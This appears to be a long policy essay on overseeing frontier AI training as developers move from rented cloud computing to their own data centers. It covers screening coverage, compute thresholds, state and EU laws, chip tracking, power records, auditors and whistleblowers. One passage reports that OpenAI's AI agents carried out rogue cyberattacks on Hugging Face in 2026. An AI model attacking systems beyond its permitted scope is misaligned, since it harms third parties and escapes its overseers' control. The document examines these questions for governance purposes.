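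Rivalry could push providers the other way, because a provider with the power to delay a customer's training run for a safety check could use that power to help its own model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, since it held about 27 percent of the company in October 2025 and also builds competing products.

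A provider with a stake in its customer is still a better check than the customer alone. Like a large employer that reports wages, Amazon keeps its own records and would find it hard to falsify them. Amazon can't be relied on to volunteer suspicions about Anthropic, but it would have less discretion in reporting a count of chip-hours.

### Why developers want their own machines

Cost is the most obvious reason, since a cloud customer pays for the chips, the building, the power and the provider's profit. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch AI, estimates that Google's newest TPUs cost 44 percent less per chip-hour to own and run than comparable Nvidia chips. DeepMind also pays no outside cloud company's margin, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's computing costs less than half of what OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips.

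Anthropic could save money by taking on more of the work itself. Recent rentals of Nvidia's latest systems cost about $16 million per megawatt a year, against $2 million for a powered shell, according to 22V Research (2026). The tenant of a shell still has to buy or lease the chips, which are the most expensive part, so most of the difference isn't a saving. But the tenant can choose cheaper chips and keep whatever margin the cloud provider would have earned.

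Custom chips strengthen the case, because a company that designs a chip around its own models, or orders one in very large numbers, has less need for a cloud provider's standard product. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. OpenAI has also been designing a chip with Broadcom.

Developers also worry about supply and secrecy. A provider that is short of chips may serve its own AI teams first. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power, and use that knowledge to compete with it. The usage records that could give a provider this insight are also the ones it would need for screening. A developer that moves training in-house to keep those records from a competitor also keeps them from a screener, even if it has no objection to screening.

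There is no documented case of a leading American developer buying or building data centers to avoid customer screening. A developer would have had little to avoid, since no rule requires cloud providers to check an American company's training in the United States. The move in-house is therefore more like the early growth of PayPal, which people chose for convenience, than like a launderer's choice of an unlicensed broker. Slow or intrusive screening could add a motive, but nobody has measured how strong it would be.

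### New rentals in 2026

Developers have also signed very large new rental contracts, so it is hard to call the move in-house a general trend. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay the British company $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are larger, at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the SpaceX bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month, compared with an average of less than $1.9 billion a month for all of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter.

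The SpaceX contracts are easier to leave than the others. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If most of that goes to cloud providers, as it did before, the rented share of frontier computing may have risen this year. Ownership of the hardware has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta now rent some of it to others, and Meta has considered doing so.

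Google, Meta and SpaceX already own most of the computing power they use, so the rented share will depend mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that both are reportedly interested in investing in their own. Anthropic expects its Direct sites to take a growing share of its investment, but its minimum payments to Microsoft and Google run until 2033 and those to Amazon until 2036. It would have to pay for that capacity even if it trained its models elsewhere.

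## Do the lessons from finance carry over to AI training?

Once customers can bypass a screener, it will catch less even if it works as well as before. How much less depends on how many customers leave, which ones, and how much leaving costs them. All three differ between people who hold crypto in their own wallets and companies that train AI in their own data centers.

### How bypass reduces what a screener catches

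The share of risky activity that a screener catches equals the share that passes through it times its chance of catching that activity. If, for illustration, 90 percent passes through and the screener catches half of that, it catches 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 percent of the total. If bypass cuts the share passing through to 20 percent, it catches 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percent. Stricter checks can't make up the difference, because even a perfect screener would now catch only 20 percent.

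This assumes that the customers who leave are as easy to catch as those who stay. But people who expect to fail the check have the most reason to leave. Suppose 90 of 100 risky customers use the intermediary. The screener has a 90% chance of catching each of 45 of them and a 10% chance of catching each of the other 45, so it would again catch half on average. If all 45 who are easy to catch leave, along with 25 of the others, the screener will catch about two of the 20 who remain.

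| Illustrative case | Share passing through | Chance of catching it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bypass | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| After bypass, with typical customers leaving | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| After bypass, with the easiest to catch leaving first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| After bypass, with perfect screening | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

In the third case, the intermediary would refuse almost no one, and its managers might take that as a sign that the checks were working.

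The largest AI developers are leaving cloud providers because they are large enough to run their own machines, not because they expect to fail a check. If the risk of a training run grows with its size, the effect on screening is much the same as if they had left to avoid it. Suppose a provider loses the five biggest of its 100 AI customers, and those five accounted for 80 percent of the risk. It still screens 95 percent of its original customers, but they account for only 20 percent of the original risk.

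### When a customer leaves

A customer moves in-house when the burden of screening outweighs the extra cost of supplying itself. That burden includes paperwork, delay, lost privacy, and the expected harm from being refused. Launderers also risk prison, so they will pay a lot to avoid the check. Cryptocurrency made self-supply so cheap that even a mild dislike of being questioned could be enough reason to switch.

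Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on rented computing and would pay up to $50 million a year to avoid screening. If running its own machines would cost $11 billion a year, it keeps renting and accepts screening. If it would cost $9 billion, the developer would leave even without screening. Screening changes the decision only if running its own machines would cost between $10 billion and $10.05 billion a year.

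The big American developers' known reasons for leaving rented machines are mostly cost, supply and secrecy, so lighter screening would do little to keep them. This also makes it less likely that modest checks would drive them out.

Foreign customers are more sensitive to the burden because many of them could change provider. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American reporting plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer screening by cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules. A French company that shares these concerns can rent from a European provider if that provider has enough chips.

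Chinese developers have fewer choices because American export controls keep them from buying the best American chips. To supply their own computing, they must use Chinese chips or smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. One site is weak evidence about China's total supply, but it suggests why a Chinese company might accept a good deal of inconvenience to rent American chips. Cloud screening works best when some other rule has already made it difficult for customers to supply themselves, which no government managed to do with crypto wallets.

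### A free wallet and a $30 billion data center

A crypto wallet is free and takes minutes to set up. By contrast, a gigawatt-scale AI site would cost roughly $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

That would rule out bypass for nearly everyone, but the developers in question already spend money on this scale. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a gigawatt site would cost about nine months of that spending. Smaller developers don't need a gigawatt, so the billions are a barrier only to frontier training. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $30,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, plus the building and power.

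Frontier AI training also involves far fewer customers than banking, so a government has less need for intermediaries. In 2023 the newsletter Interconnected argued for treating clouds like banks partly because enforcement would be easier, because the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies matter for AI. Enforcement would be easier, but banks are useful to the state because their customers far outnumber them, and frontier training has about as many large providers as developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A government could easily contact all of them directly. A cloud provider would still give it a second set of records and someone other than the developer who can stop the work.

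### Finding the developer

Developers that leave the cloud are also much easier to find than people who leave a crypto exchange. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power. A building that draws a gigawatt, enough to supply roughly a million American homes, is hard to hide. Even the Horinger estimate came from researchers in another country. Unlike the Tornado Cash contracts, American developers also have offices, directors and assets that a court can reach.

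But seeing a building doesn't show what its chips are doing, and American courts have little power over a building in Inner Mongolia. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also warns that a small untracked share of the world's chips could still be a large number. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, and one percent of that is 157,000. If somebody could gather that many in one place and run them at 40 percent of full speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 19 days. President Biden's 2023 order singled out runs of that size.

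### After the training run

Regulators could recover some control over cryptocurrency because most holders had to cash out through a company that knew who they were. After an AI model is trained, there is no later step at which its users must go through an intermediary as reliably. A developer that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people needs an enormous number of chips and may well rent them, but someone who wants to use a model privately needs very few. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that might train a frontier model with the few that can run a copy of it.

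*Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern models in use, reports a broader objection from a critic named Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through cloud companies partly obsolete because users no longer depend on a small number of clouds. This is a good objection to relying on clouds to control use, but it is weaker against screening training, since somebody has to train the open model first and may have rented the chips from a cloud company.

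Moving the check from training to use would also make it more intrusive. A provider that measures a training run learns how many chips one company used, but one that monitors use may have to look at what individual people ask the model. Unusual patterns alone might not reveal dangerous uses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that such uses will always need enough computing power to stand out to a cloud provider.

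Investigators also have no public record of AI training like the ledgers that record crypto payments. When a developer trains a model in its own building, only the developer has the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls gaps like this the main limitation of cloud providers' billing data.

Developers do publish some information voluntarily. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how well they predict unseen text (lower is better). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that labs rarely share such data. A company with something to hide would presumably share less, and an investigator couldn't use these figures to find out who had trained a harmful model.

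### How much one miss matters

Money-laundering rules can be worth having even if most dirty money gets through, because each payment the banks stop reduces the harm a little. Barnett argues that this reasoning fails for catastrophically dangerous models, whether they could do the damage directly or help build a model that could. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

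Stopping 90 percent of money laundering would be an excellent result for a bank supervisor, but the same rate is too low if the goal is to stop every such training run. In an invented example, developers attempt ten runs and the authorities have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

How much this matters depends on whether such models are close, which people in the field dispute, and on what the screening is for. If the government mainly wants to know who is training large models, as it did under the 2023 order, it can miss one and still learn a lot from the others. But preventing a particular kind of model from ever existing would require nearly perfect cloud screening, and equally strong oversight of developers that don't rent their computing power.

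### Two readings of what cloud screening is worth

On one reading, in-house training defeats cloud screening where it matters most. Interconnected expected nearly everyone to rent, except the occasional company with a lot of money or unusual compliance needs. Those exceptions now include Google, Meta and SpaceX. About half of the leading American developers' computing power is already in-house, where even perfect cloud screening would miss it, and the developers that still rent could leave when their contracts allow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that governments have so far used control over chips to restrict what adversaries can do, and that the limits of this approach are even more apparent when a country tries to govern its own developers.

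The same facts can also be read to mean that the government still needs cloud providers to find foreign developers, smaller developers, and customers who hide behind other companies. It already knows the few firms that can afford to stop using the cloud, so it doesn't need a provider's help to find them.

Some recent evidence supports this. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still working out how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. If cloud providers had been reporting large foreign customers since 2024, as Commerce once proposed, the bureau might already have had at least some of this information, though only for rentals through American providers and their foreign resellers.

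The November rule also had an effect almost at once. According to a CNBC report summarized in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), sellers of Nvidia chips told some specialized cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule requires a license only above about 760 H100s. The sellers seem to have dropped a whole category of customers, as banks do when customers are too much trouble to check. Such caution makes the rule harder to evade, but it also cuts off Chinese companies whose computing needs are too small to concern the American government.

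Screening is weaker against customers who hide their identity, because they will work hardest to get around it. Interconnected points out that blacklisted companies have already used subsidiaries and shell companies to rent chips, and proposes an automatic report whenever an unknown new customer starts using AI computing, though nearly every honest start-up would also fit that description. Allison and Triolo add that providers would probably have to ask customers for details such as how they test their models for safety, but a customer willing to lie about its owner would presumably lie about those details too.

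They also suggest a smaller role that would suit the second reading. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, and cloud companies would only confirm that a report existed. This would reduce how much sensitive information passes between countries and let officials spot a customer that had rented many chips but reported nothing.

The second reading is more convincing for export controls, because the customers that the United States wants to exclude can't easily buy the same chips. The first is more convincing for oversight of the most capable American models. A cloud provider could check OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports while those companies rent its computers, but a safety regime that relied on cloud providers would have no independent check on Google, which trains its models in its own data centers.

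### Cheaper training

Both readings assume that serious training remains expensive, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about a tenfold drop each year, with an 80 percent range from two to 50 times. The estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300 times, because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used and researchers must fit trends to a few models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure of 60 by weighting different capability levels, though the median of its estimates is 16.

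These differences matter a great deal for a threshold. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need two years later to reach the same capability in the same time, and what they would cost at an assumed $30,000 each.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | H100s needed after two years | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | $975 million |
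| 2 times | About 8,100 | $244 million |
| 10 times | 325 | $10 million |
| 50 times | 13 | $390,000 |

Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Two years at that rate would cut the $10 million to about $4.4 million.

At the central guess, the later run would use only 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the old threshold, and fewer than half the chips needed to trigger the November rule. A provider could host the run without having to report it, and a customer who wanted to avoid screening could buy the hardware for the price of a small office building. Less training would pass through the provider, and the provider would detect a smaller share of what did, so both factors in the coverage model would fall. Officials could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary customers.

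The decline might help cloud screening for a while. When a capability takes 3,250 chips to train instead of 32,500, many more companies can afford to rent them for three months, and few of those companies have their own data center. Cloud providers would then see training runs that used to happen only at a few very large companies. If the decline continued at the same pace, a year later the chips required would be few enough for companies to buy instead of rent.

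Whether this is a serious problem depends on which models the government worries about. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. If the government worries about the newest and most capable models, only a few companies will be able to build them. But if it worries about any model with a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the number of developers that can build one will keep growing.

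*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) suggests that even frontier developers may lose their lead. In its mathematical model, a developer with a constant budget of $1,000 eventually comes close to one whose budget grows exponentially, because additional computing brings ever smaller improvements while better chips and methods help everyone. But the paper measures the gap in training loss, and a small gap in loss could still mean a large difference in what the models can do.

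Small developers may benefit less than the headline rates of efficiency improvement imply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any scale. Epoch AI cautions that such results extrapolate from tiny experiments to runs 100,000 times larger.

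Some cheap models also depend on expensive ones, since developers can train a small model on a large model's output. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97 percent of the large model's capabilities with 3 percent of its computing budget. Small developers can use this method to follow the frontier at low cost, but only after someone has trained the large model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the cause is more efficient training, thresholds based on computing power are going out of date faster than older estimates imply. In gw's Shortform (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two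 years, then did so while applying two years of accumulated research. Cotra and colleagues' chart plots loss against release dates, so it can't by itself show whether training became more efficient or OpenAI did more of it.

AI training would also become more like cryptocurrency if developers could spread a run over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large central sites are easier to oversee because they are easy to detect and few companies control them. But as of December 2025, the largest projects training over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing as the largest models, and Epoch AI thought them unlikely to catch up this decade. Large companies can link their own data centers, but those would still be big and easy to spot.

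One response to falling costs is to measure the model instead of the computing used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of the evaluation group METR, who thinks this is a better basis for limits than computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

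The proposal has another difficulty when applied to cloud screening. A provider can work out an upper limit on a customer's computing from the bill, but measuring loss requires running the model on a test. The developer can do that wherever its machines are, but a cloud provider would need access to the model its customer most wants to protect.

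## Who could carry the duty when a developer trains on its own computers?

When Google trains a model in its own data center, it still keeps the records a cloud provider would have kept, because its engineers need to know how many chips ran and for how long. But no outsider holds a copy or can refuse to keep providing the computing power. A government can ask the developer for the records, or it can get some of the information from the chip seller, the company that runs or leases out the building, or an auditor required by law.

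### The developer itself

Lawmakers have mostly started by placing the duty on the developer, which knows more about its training runs than anyone else. But like a self-employed plumber reporting income, the developer keeps the only full set of records and has the most to gain from misstating them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether they own or rent the computers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the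 risks from using their models inside the company, even if those models are never released to the public.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 aligned it with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York assigned oversight to its Department of Financial Services, whose predecessor, the state banking department, once told PayPal it was running an illegal bank. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares with RAISE and SB 53.

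The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they train them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and record the computing used. A developer running 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month.

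| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Without undue delay |
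| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

The state penalties are tiny for these companies. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 averages about $1 million every 13 minutes. The attorneys general of the three states enforce the laws and can go to court. The Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market.

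In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply, and that its author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, a gap that better drafting could fix.

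The state knows only what the developer tells it, and that problem is harder to fix. Danish taxpayers hid 37 percent of the income that nobody else reported. An AI company would probably report more honestly than a self-employed taxpayer, because it has hundreds of employees who would notice a false report, but it also has more to hide from competitors and regulators. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable for a first law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the other half of California's approach, in which government bodies check what companies disclose. It finds that the state still needs to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

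Checking is at least feasible. Only a few companies may meet the thresholds today, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, so a state with a modest staff could examine every large frontier developer. The IRS, by comparison, can audit well under 1 percent of individual taxpayers in a year.

### Federal bills

Congress has not put comparable duties on developers. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

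The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The draft's frontier provisions closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The dispute is mainly over the state AI laws it would override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many of them.

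Congress has moved slowly even with the Hugging Face attacks in the news. In late August, one House Democrat was still pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, ten members from both parties wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Less than two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate negotiations had stalled.

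The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation, but notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

### The chip maker or seller

A chip seller knows which chips each customer bought and how many. An official could use those records to calculate the most computing a buyer could do in a month, much as a cloud provider can from a bill. But the records don't show whether the buyer trained anything. The closest precedent is the maker of DNA synthesizers, which may know little about how a machine is used after the sale.

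Even sales records have gaps. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, which may know the final customer better than Nvidia does. Google designs its own TPUs, so the developer and the chip designer are the same company. A duty to report Google's supply would have to fall on an outside supplier such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips. TSMC could report how many chips it made, but probably not which building they ended up in.

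No federal law requires sellers to report when they sell a developer in the United States a large number of AI chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, came closest, but it put the duty on the owner. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed, had to report its location and computing power. That would have covered the largest in-house sites.

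The law is stricter for chips that go abroad. Sellers already need export licenses for many destinations and, since November 2026, for some foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers. The Chip Security Act would add checks after the sale. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.

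Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip. One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known position. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Beijing can't reply to a server in Singapore fast enough to appear to be there, provided that nobody has stolen the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

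The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff said privately that they could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. A later announcement by Nvidia supports his account. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

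Inspections could also work if the inspectors arrive unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House committee's version of the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could let the people being inspected move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent the same problem.

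The Chip Security Act was still a proposal in early December. On December 3, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed including it and two other chip bills in the annual defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good.

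The act would do almost nothing, however, about an American developer training in the United States. It covers chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries, so it would not cover a chip that Meta installs in Ohio. Even if Congress extended it to domestic chips, the location signal would only confirm where the chip was.

Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that record how much work they do, or that stop working at large scale unless someone renews their permission, though no law requires either. Such features would raise the same problems as a built-in check on a DNA synthesizer. They would also create a new risk, since a thief who stole the codes for a remote shutdown might be able to disable thousands of chips at once. Reporting chip sales avoids that risk because it requires no change to the chips. Officials could compare the sales with a developer's own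 figures and ask about any large difference. But this would work badly for smuggled chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that people smuggle computers containing such chips into China.

### The operator or landlord

A landlord at one of Anthropic's planned sites can learn something about the computing from the tenant's electricity use, even though it won't be a cloud provider. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each H100, with its share of the networking and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site can then power about 71,000 chips, which at 40 percent of full speed would complete 10^26 operations in about 41 days. But the landlord has to know what kind of chip the tenant uses, because chips that do twice as much work per watt would finish in half the time.

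The pattern of power use is another clue. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, thousands of chips paused and restarted together, and Meta's engineers reported that this could make a data center's power use jump by tens of megawatts. But operators have good reasons to even out these jumps with batteries or dummy calculations, which would also disguise the training.

The landlord is like Synapse's partner banks, which held the money but not the ledger showing whose it was. A landlord with only one tenant also can't spot unusual behavior by comparing it with other tenants' behavior, and may have built the whole site for that tenant.

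No American law requires a landlord to report what a tenant trains. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. SB 53 left this out. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. The reports are meant to improve efficiency and don't cover what the computers do, but they give governments an independent list of large sites.

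Google, Meta and SpaceX run most of their own buildings, so no landlord could carry the duty there. The remaining outsider at those sites is often the electric utility, which has no stake in the model and already meters the power. But a developer can also generate power in-house. The first Colossus site in Memphis ran partly on gas turbines installed next to it, so the utility's meter would have missed some of the load. Power records can help find a large site and check whether a developer's account of it is plausible, while revealing few of the developer's secrets. But whoever keeps those records could not reasonably be required to identify training runs.

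### An outside auditor

Unlike the other candidates, an auditor has no role in training until the law creates one. China similarly added an intermediary when it put NetsUnion between the payment apps and the banks. A more familiar precedent is the accountant who examines a company's books on behalf of investors. Auditing can bring an outside party back into training that has moved in-house, and it can cover every site a developer owns, including those with private power plants and chips the developer designed itself.

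Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance each year, starting January 1, 2028. A company that crosses the threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

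California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Neither California nor New York required them when Illinois acted. Governor Newsom has since signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

Outside reviewers already examine frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developer. METR tested GPT-5 for about three weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR could read the model's written reasoning, which the public can't see. It also sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the model was made, and largely had to trust the answers. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve METR's report before publication.

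Government testers have had wide access too. In 2025 Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its systems with the protections removed, so that testers could look for weaknesses. Reviews like these can reveal a lot about what a finished model does, but they don't establish how many models a company trained or whether it reported all of them.

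To check for undisclosed training runs, an auditor would need the developer's chip inventory, the logs of the software that assigns work to the chips, and the electricity bills. The auditor would compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours logged, much like reconciling a bank account. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the logs account for only 200 million, 16 million are missing, or about 7 percent. At 40 percent of full speed, the missing hours would be enough for 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold. Chips break and sit idle, so a gap of that size may well have an innocent explanation. The auditor would have to look at which chips were unaccounted for and when, because a training run needs thousands of them at the same time.

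Such an auditor would learn about unreleased models and future plans, the same information that developers fear their cloud providers will exploit. The auditor could work on the developer's premises and take away only totals, but would still intrude more than any of the other candidates. Unlike Amazon or Microsoft, though, an auditor need not sell a competing product.

The developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor less reason to find fault. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the energy company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that proved badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and limiting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. A state could do the same for AI, or choose the auditor itself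 and charge the developer.

Reviewers would have to come from a small field. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. None of these moves is improper, and the office needs people who understand the subject. But a reviewer may be reluctant to offend a company that could later hire them.

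### Employees who speak up

An annual audit can miss a training run that someone deliberately leaves out of the logs, but the engineers who worked on it know it happened. Whistleblower protection costs very little and gives the state a chance of hearing from them.

Existing whistleblower protection is uneven. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to set up confidential channels for concerns, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards that critics had wanted. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips may know about a hidden training run but not be covered.

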